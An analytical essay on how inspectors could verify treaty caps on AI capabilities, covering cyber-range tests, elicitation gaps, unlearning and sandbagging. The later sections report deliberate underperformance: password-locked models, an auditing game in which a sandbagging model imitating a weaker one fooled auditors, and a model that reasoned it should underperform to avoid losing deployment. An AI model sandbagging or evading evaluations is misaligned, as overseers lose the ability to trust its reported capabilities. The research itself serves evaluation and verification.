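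A cap would need to specify how many attempts count, because a 5% success rate matters more when failed attempts have few consequences. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can try 100 times in private. An attacker on a live network may alert the defenders on the first attempt, and a failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks.

The formula also assumes that each attempt is a fair and separate trial. If a tool is broken or the instructions are unclear, a system could fail 300 times for the same irrelevant reason. In April, Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the office-computer part of the range, so the failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

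Inspectors can learn more from a failed test by recording how far the system got. On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A system that regularly stops two steps from the end should get a certificate that expires much sooner than one for a system that never gets past the third step, even though both have a success rate of zero.

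### How quickly a negative result expires

AISI's range results from 2026 show how briefly a reassuring result can last:

| Results reported | Range | System | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
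| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

As of April, no model had completed Cooling Tower, but AISI reported a month later that one had. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced a separate set of ranges, concluded that current systems were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers" and that their results varied widely between runs. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a better-defended network every time. Annual treaty inspections could have missed all of these changes.

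Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. If models kept solving tests this quickly, inspectors would need to start building the next test before they had used the current one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is still good evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, at least with the tools and budget it had, but the broader belief that AI systems could not do the task no longer holds. A treaty certificate would therefore have to identify the exact version of a model, not just its name. Epoch AI found that people had disagreed about Mythos Preview's hacking ability partly because some were discussing an early version, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to selected partners.

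The owner of a certified system could also switch to someone else's system. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone can download, did about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. By August, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help had spread beyond a small group of closed models.

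### How close the tests come to real operations

The case for dangerous-capability tests is that they come closer than any others to the function a treaty would limit. They are tied to a mission, like the changes that SALT II required on the Soviet tankers, since breaking into a realistic network is very nearly the mission itself. They can also catch a narrow system that a measure of breadth would miss. When a model succeeds repeatedly at such a test, as both Astra models did, its owner will find it hard to argue that it lacks the ability.

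Results from cyber ranges are still a weak guide to real operations in some respects, mainly because most ranges lack active defenders. In 2026 the US cyber security agency, CISA, sent its own teams to attack two critical infrastructure organisations. The teams gained deep access to both, but only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). An attacker's results can therefore vary greatly with the defenders, and a range without security staff doesn't test for this.

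It may also leave out what the models do worst. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% both on individual network attack tasks and on finding and exploiting software flaws. But it scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Yet the model broke into Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network, in every run that finished. The two findings are compatible because the targets differed and Zero Energy had the router error. But under a treaty that banned systems able to "compromise a hardened network", GPT-6 Astra could have been allowed based on one test and banned based on the other.

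A cap on the most advanced hacking would not prevent most of the damage either. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Much of the rise came from cheap models and freely available attack software. A system well below the cap could do a lot of harm to an organisation that had neglected basic precautions.

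Tests also saturate, which means that the best systems reach the top score and the test can no longer distinguish them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Saturation doesn't matter if the cap is within the test's range, since a system with full marks is clearly over the cap. But a saturated test can't be used to enforce a higher cap, or to show whether one side's system has moved far ahead of the other's.

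### Why a military cap is harder to test

A developer that tests for civilian risks can take precautions even when the results are uncertain. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Because the company was testing its own model, it could take precautions without convincing a rival or showing anyone how the tests worked.

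Suppose a treaty caps a military ability, such as how well an AI system may attack air defence networks. A realistic test needs an accurate copy of such a network. If the system's owner builds a copy of its rival's network, the rival can see how much the owner's spies have learned. If the rival provides a copy instead, the owner gets a practice target. In either case, anyone who watches a successful run learns a method of attack.

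Civilian testers already face a mild version of this problem. While Irregular was preparing *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular told the affected parties but left the technical details out of its report because some of the flaws might still exist in systems in use. Hostile states would have much less reason to warn each other about such flaws.

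Armed forces have their own cyber ranges, and at least some of the programmes they test are secret. eSecurity Planet's *Lee Rossey* (2026), a profile of an engineer who builds ranges, mentions work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on more than 30 classified and unclassified programmes. A rival is therefore unlikely to see the results of the most realistic military tests.

Even the baseline for a comparison may be secret. Hong and colleagues could measure what AI added because they had a group of novices working without it. To measure what AI adds to a navy's ability to find submarines, inspectors would need to know how well the navy already finds them.

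Giving a rival the test itself could also help it improve the capability that the treaty was meant to limit. A simulated network that scores attacks automatically is close to what a developer needs to train a model by trial and error. The rival could run its model on the network thousands of times and reward the attacks that worked.

For hacking, the parties could avoid some of these problems by commissioning a fictional network from a neutral builder. It would reveal neither side's real defences, and a system that repeatedly broke into it would have strong general skills. But the parties would need a new network for each round of tests, since systems could by then have been trained on the old one. A fictional substitute would be less useful for testing whether a system can find submarines, because that requires recordings of real submarines.

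## Capability that tests miss or that is added later

Honest, competent testers can still record a score far below what a system can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test records and the best performance anyone could obtain from the same system. Inspectors may miss an ability because they used a poor prompt, allowed too little time or left out a useful tool. The owner may also add the ability after the inspectors leave, by using a better prompt, more time or better tools. In both cases, the model's weights could be the same ones that passed, without anyone having deliberately made the system underperform.

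### Getting more from the same model

The easiest way to raise a model's score is to change the prompt. A tester might include a few solved problems, or ask the model to work step by step before answering. The second method, called chain-of-thought prompting, lets the model build on the intermediate steps it has written out.

A system can also do more when it is allowed many attempts. This works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise, as when a repaired program passes its tests or a stolen password opens an account. Without such a check, software can pick the most common answer or have a second model rate the candidates, but either method may select a wrong answer.

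Extra inference compute can also go into one long attempt. Testers usually measure the compute used in an attempt in tokens. A model with a budget of 50 million tokens can try an approach that fails, detect the failure and try another, while a model with 100,000 may run out of tokens first. Long attempts eventually exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the scaffold has to summarise the earlier work, which is called compaction.

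Scaffolds and tools change the information available to a model. *Context Scaling* (2026) distinguishes between using compute to think about fixed information and getting better information through search, memory, tools and observation. A hacking system that can scan a network learns things it could not work out however long it thought.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, usually with far less computation than the original training. A developer can also combine several models, so that one makes a plan, others carry out parts of it and another checks the results.

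### Compute-equivalent gain

These techniques are hard to compare, because one might add ten points to a maths score and another five points to a coding score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. They asked how much more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique:

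compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train one that performs equally well without the technique. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct solutions, chose among them. The pair outperformed a single model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain (C′/C) was more than 26.

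Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5. Some cost almost nothing to add but made the system much more expensive to run:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 in maths | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
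| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times higher |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the studies they relied on may have used benchmarks that favored the techniques being tested. A figure can also be high because extra training does little for a particular test, which makes any other improvement look large by comparison. Several of these techniques are now standard, so a tester in 2026 would start with many of the gains already included. The finding about cost is more durable, because it shows how little extra training an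 owner may need.

That matters for a treaty based on training compute. The agreement in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training above 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using older models of any size and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For an older model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23 FLOP, so most of the fine-tuning they studied would be legal.

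Prompts and scaffolds would not count towards either limit. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the ban's threshold, and adds a scaffold that improves performance on some tasks as much as using five times the training compute would. On those tasks, the model with the scaffold would match one trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the limit. MIRI acknowledges that the effects of later training and inference compute are uncertain, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that future agreements may need to address both.

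### What larger budgets reveal

For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers tested six language models on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. A model could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. Half of the attempts included feedback on whether each answer was right, while the rest only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

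Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, but the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, and on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering.

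The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small because testers already give models up to about 16 million tokens, so the usual scores included most of the benefit. The usual budget on HealthBench is only 16,000 tokens, but the gain was still small because a model giving medical advice has little to check its answer against, whereas a model writing software can run the program and see whether it works.

Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, with gains ranging from about 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 when it wasn't told. The researchers gave credit if any answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker needs to succeed only once, but too generous for tasks where somebody has to act on a single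 answer.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of a larger token budget on hacking ability as a time horizon. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimate for the best models of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. AISI and Irregular also concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

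According to AISI, a task that would take a person a minute requires thousands of tokens, an hour-long task requires millions, and a week's work requires billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are likely to include the ones most important to measure for a treaty. No model completed AISI's range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an inspector who stopped at 10 million would have found that every system failed.

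Even a budget of 50 million tokens may be too small to show the most a system can do. The newest models in AISI's study scored higher with more than 100 million tokens. If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound.

### What better scaffolds reveal

Some of the largest gains from changing the scaffold have been on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold. That scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, the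 same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in blaming the scaffold for a low score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, but these do not account for the gap, since TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% in the second scaffold with its reasoning effort set to none.

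Other comparisons found much smaller effects. METR, a non-profit, measures AI systems' time horizons, meaning how long a task they can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with commercial ones designed for particular models and reports no significant difference. When METR resampled its results, Anthropic's Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its time horizon.

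Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the same model's success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the tokens it used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold that uses many tokens could therefore perform much worse than others under a tight token budget but nearly as well under a generous one.

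These results are compatible, because the size of the gap depends on what the first test left out. METR's scaffolds already let a system work for a long time, use tools and learn from its actions. ARC Prize used a minimal scaffold to make models easier to compare and their weaknesses easier to see. Inspectors may therefore be able to remove much of the gap by using competent general-purpose scaffolds.

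But inspectors may not know that something is missing. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the model had already solved hard mathematical problems and beaten a Pokémon game, so its failure at simple puzzles looked suspicious. If a supposedly narrow system scored low outside its declared domain, inspectors would expect that result and have less reason to check the scaffold.

### Fine-tuning to find the ceiling

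A tester can also try to measure a system's maximum capability directly by training it to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious users could train a downloaded model further, so tests of the released version alone would not show the full risk.

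Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On most biology tests it scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level.

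Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking scores. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to the kind of mistakes the model made, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. The model had already had extensive training in working independently, so more training on hacking added little. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

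OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field. Testing the fine-tuned model gave a far stronger basis for a decision than testing the released version, but it did not establish the limit of the model's capability. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of that limit for several reasons, including small training datasets and simple scaffolds. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone with the same weights and better data might have achieved better results.

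The problem would be harder for a treaty. The attacker in the study could not build the model, but a state that had built its own would have the original data, the training software and people who knew how to use them. OpenAI also used its own best training methods to make its estimate. To make a similar estimate, foreign inspectors would need the model's weights and comparable training methods, and few owners would willingly supply either.

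### Removed abilities and hidden ones

The released gpt-oss model scored zero in biology because it refused to answer. It had the ability, which further training exposed. A state that wanted to turn a general model into a permitted narrow one might go beyond refusal and try to remove the model's other abilities, a process called unlearning. Inspectors would then have to decide whether an ability was absent or only suppressed.

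A relearning test can help show whether a model altered to remove an ability still has it. The tester gives the altered model a small amount of relevant training and compares it with a model that never had the ability. If the altered model recovers much faster, or regains knowledge that the training material did not contain, the ability was probably still there in some form. Che, Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could undo leading unlearning methods with 16 steps of fine-tuning or fewer, a tiny amount of training, so a low score after unlearning is poor evidence that an ability is gone.

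Leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start seems to work better, if the developer leaves out enough. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had no such reduction, and found that the two did about equally well in biology once both stopped refusing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in 2025 with a much stricter filter. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, but could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it.

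Treaty parties should therefore trust a system that never learned an ability more than one whose owner says the ability has been removed. The treaty should also require that both systems be tested with access to a search tool, since an ability missing from the weights may appear when the system can look things up.

Fast recovery in a relearning test is strong evidence that the ability was hidden, but slow recovery may mean only that the tester used the wrong material or stopped too soon. Other capability tests have the same asymmetry. A relearning test also leaves the inspectors with a more dangerous model than they started with, which they would have to guard or destroy.

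### Joining narrow models

A ban on general systems might fail even if every permitted model were narrow. Suppose a state has ten permitted models, each for a separate domain such as chemistry, logistics, weather or satellite images. A programmer could put them behind a single menu that sends each request to the right model. By the simple breadth formula described earlier, each model has a breadth of 1, but the joined system has a breadth of 10 if all ten score equally well, even though no model has gained any ability.

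That score would exaggerate the danger. The menu could answer a chemistry question and then a weather question, but it could not take a broad goal such as supplying an army through the winter, divide it into parts and notice when two models' answers conflicted. If people do this work, the arrangement is much like a staff using several specialised programs. If a language model does it, that model is probably already general.

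Existing evidence mostly concerns systems built around a general model. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that software from Poetiq, a small start-up, had scored 54% on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best commercial model on its own, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%. Poetiq's software has the model propose an answer, criticise it, improve it and check it, with no retraining, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*. Ordinary software can therefore raise a system's score above that of the best single model on sale, although Poetiq's system cost $30 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the difference in scores may also come from comparing different models. Because Gemini 3 Pro is already a general model, the result does not show that software can make narrow models general.

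Davidson and colleagues describe a system closer to the treaty case. It used several copies of GPT-4 to control laboratory equipment. Given a one-line request to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could search for a method, write instructions for the machines and interpret the results. The equipment was specialised, but GPT-4 did the planning. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people could also combine two general models to produce harmful results that neither would reliably produce alone.

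The case for worrying about combinations is therefore strongest when one component can plan, and that component might not need to be very good at anything else. For example, a treaty that used Burden and colleagues' pass mark would permit GPT-3.5-Turbo as "narrow" and leave its owner free to connect it to ten expert models. Inspectors should test declared models together and pay particular attention to any that accepts open-ended instructions. It is not yet known how capable a planner has to be before the whole system becomes dangerous.

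### Testing with the best known set-up

The most direct remedy is to close as much of the gap as possible during the test. Davidson and colleagues recommended in 2023 that evaluators use the best available techniques and treat the result as a lower bound. The best scaffold can differ between models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models across several scaffolds and found that, at a given cost, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. On the GAIA benchmark, the same switch of scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others. They advise anyone measuring a system's maximum ability to try several scaffolds and use the highest score.

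Inspectors also need to know when to stop raising a test's token budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped changing as the budget grows. This would give a treaty a better stopping rule than a fixed number of tokens. It could take a lot of compute for the longest tasks, since AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens while rebuilding existing software from scratch.

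The owner may have a better scaffold than the inspectors. Developers can train a model inside their own scaffold and adjust each to suit the other, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect this may help explain why Claude models do so well in Claude Code. A treaty could require the owner to hand over its best scaffold for the test. But an owner that wanted a low score would have reason to withhold the latest version, and it could write a better one the following month.

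### Adding a safety margin

If inspectors cannot rule out capability that tests miss or that is added later, they can allow for it by starting restrictions at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. They cite a policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

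Here is how a margin could work in a treaty, with an invented limit and test score. The treaty bans systems with an 80% time horizon above 8 hours on hacking tasks. Inspectors give a system 2.5 million tokens per task and measure a horizon of 1.5 hours, less than a fifth of the limit. In AISI's results, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplied one model's horizon by 6 and the estimate for the best models by 7. With those margins:

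1.5 hours × 6 = 9 hours

1.5 hours × 7 = 10.5 hours

The system passes on its measured score but fails when either margin is applied. With a margin of 7, a system passes only if its measured horizon is about 69 minutes or less.

The difficulty is choosing the margin, since the reported pairs give very different answers:

| System and test | Change | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
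| A recent model on AISI's hacking tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games | Reasoning kept, old moves summarised | 13.3% | 38.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | Scaffold that preserves reasoning | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks | 8 million to 32 million tokens | Not stated | Barely changed | About 1 |

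Even on one benchmark, the choice of factor could decide whether a system passes. Suppose a treaty set a limit of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 and a system scored 20%. It would pass with Astra's factor, which gives 32%, and fail with Sol's, which gives 58%. Astra's factor is also misleadingly small, because a score that starts at 62.7% cannot double.

The margin must also depend on how the test was run. If the inspectors had already used 50 million tokens and a good scaffold, multiplying the result by 6 would count the same improvement twice. They would still need some margin for techniques not yet invented, but past results are little help in setting its size. A large margin would also ban some systems that could never reach the limit, which would be unfair to their owners.

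### Retesting and certifying the whole system

Scheduled retests would limit how long an outdated result could stand. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that their performance improved significantly. A certificate based on the January scores would have understated what the models could do a month later, even if the models themselves had not changed.

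The right interval between inspections depends partly on how inspectors test. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, by AISI's estimates, the hacking horizon of the best models doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per task, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. Inspectors who used the smaller budget would therefore think they had more time between visits. These figures describe successive new models. For an unchanged model, the calendar alone would be a poor trigger, because a retest may be needed when someone publishes a much better scaffold or when prices fall far enough to make larger budgets affordable.

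Retests also come too late for some purposes. Scheduling them can limit how long a violation lasts, but by the time a model fails its second inspection, its owner has been able to use it since the first and may have copies elsewhere.

The remaining remedy is to certify the whole system instead of the model alone. The certificate would name the version of the weights, the scaffold, the tools and other connected models, and the largest token budget allowed for a task. This fits the evidence better than a certificate for "GPT-6 Astra", since TNW is right that the assembled system that scored 99.9% differs from the model on sale. It would also let a treaty permit a useful system under strict conditions without implying that its model can do nothing else.

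Such a certificate would cover only the set-up that the inspectors tested. The owner could use the same weights in another scaffold, so a treaty that limits possession would still need a test of the weights in the most capable known set-up. A whole-system test might be enough for a treaty that limits only deployment, if the rival could confirm that the system in use was the one tested.

Somebody would also have to decide which changes invalidate a certificate. If every change counted, an army would need a new inspection whenever it updated a map or corrected a prompt. A training-compute threshold like the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models would miss some large improvements, since OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score without further training.

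## Deliberate underperformance and models that recognise tests

A larger token budget or a better scaffold brings out more of a system's ability only if the system is not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A developer can train or instruct a model to sandbag, or a model can do it without anyone having intended it. In both cases inspectors see what looks like an ordinary low score.

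### Hiding by the owner and hiding by the model

For a treaty between rivals, the more serious case is a developer or state that hides a model's ability. The treaty gives such a party a reason to want low scores. It controls the training, chooses which version to hand over, and can switch the ability back on once the inspectors have gone. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

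If a model underperforms without its owner's instruction, its test results mislead the owner as well as the inspectors. An army can't rely on a skill that its system won't show, so its government would have as much reason as the rival to detect the underperformance, and would probably help the inspectors. This kind of underperformance matters more for a treaty like MIRI's draft, which aims to stop anyone from building superhuman AI, because both governments could certify a dangerous system in good faith.

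The two cases may be hard to tell apart. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a model may also learn to underperform by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability and only suppresses it. A state caught with a sandbagging model could claim that this had happened.

### Evidence that models can sandbag

Van der Weij and colleagues first demonstrated deliberate underperformance in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how a standing instruction told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information, and how the model then failed questions that it readily answered under ordinary instructions. Van der Weij and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while maintaining their scores on general questions. They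 also got models to aim for a particular score.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later experiment that used the MMLU academic questions. The researchers recorded each model's normal score, told it what score to aim for and measured the difference. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to sandbag. This makes sense, since failing on request is a way of following instructions, but it suggests that the problem will grow as models improve.

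There is much less evidence of models sandbagging on their own. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes another study, in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics and that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers had not told it to underperform, but they had given it both the goal and the warning.

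CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, reports that, as of January 2026, models could sandbag when prompted but there was no evidence of their attempting it spontaneously. The leading models have changed several times since. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but conceded that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believed.

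### What training recovers from password-locked models

To test whether a method can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. They build password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They measure the model's score with the password, then try to reach that score without it.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model "possesses" a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a whole dictionary. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt.

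They locked models on several tasks, including 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 maths problems and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions from other sources. On tasks that required long answers, a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred solutions, probably because a model learns very little from a one-letter answer.

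Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. This helps inspectors, who can't write examples for every task on a treaty's list.

The method worked less well when the examples were poor. If many of them were wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them, adding more didn't help. With solutions from a weaker model as examples, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but didn't reach its own full ability. When good examples were unavailable but the researchers could recognise a good answer, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. This recovered most of the performance if the model had passable examples to start from.

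Inspectors could easily get good example solutions for law or logistics. They would struggle if a system was better than any human expert, because nobody could write the solutions. They could still judge the results of some skills, such as hacking, but they would need a navy's secret records to check submarine detections.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried the same approach on a model whose hidden ability was locked more securely. Better prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on coding tasks. The researchers recommend that testers use fine-tuning whenever they can.

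### Five models and a team of auditors

Testers find it easier to recover a hidden ability when they know it is there. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI and two partner organisations, examined whether a team could spot sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it.

One team built five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they hid some of their ability. The other three were honest, but the team had altered them to make them look suspicious. A second team, the auditors, received the weights and test scores of all five, along with a small model they knew to be honest. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each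 honest one at most 50%.

| Model | What the builders had done | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid hacking ability only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

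The auditors judged only Oak correctly in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They were probably less sure than their figures suggest, since the rules rewarded extreme answers, but they had still accused all three honest models.

Cedar was hard to catch because its builders had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, including its mistakes. New prompts misled the auditors, because honest models sometimes improved more than Cedar did, even when the prompt was unrelated to the task. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test as suspiciously close to half. Yew was a padded copy of the small model that the auditors had as their honest reference. The auditors found Yew's failures suspicious because they expected a bigger model to do better.

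In an earlier trial game, the builders made little effort to deceive the auditors, who caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and made no false accusations. A government hiding a banned system would probably try harder than the builders did in either game.

Training was the only method that always brought out the hidden ability. The auditors fine-tuned Cedar on one correct answer from a test, and its score on that test rose above the level it reached with the password. They ran out of time before they could try this on Oak's hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that a single example would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than unlock the hidden ability.

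The two sandbagging models resemble two ways of cheating on a treaty. A state that passed off a general system as narrow would have to hide many abilities, as Cedar did. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on hacking and 41 on noughts and crosses, so inspectors who trained such a system in one domain might expose hidden abilities in others. A state that hid a single skill to stay under a cap would have a model more like Oak. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, so inspectors would have to train such a model on the capped skill itself.

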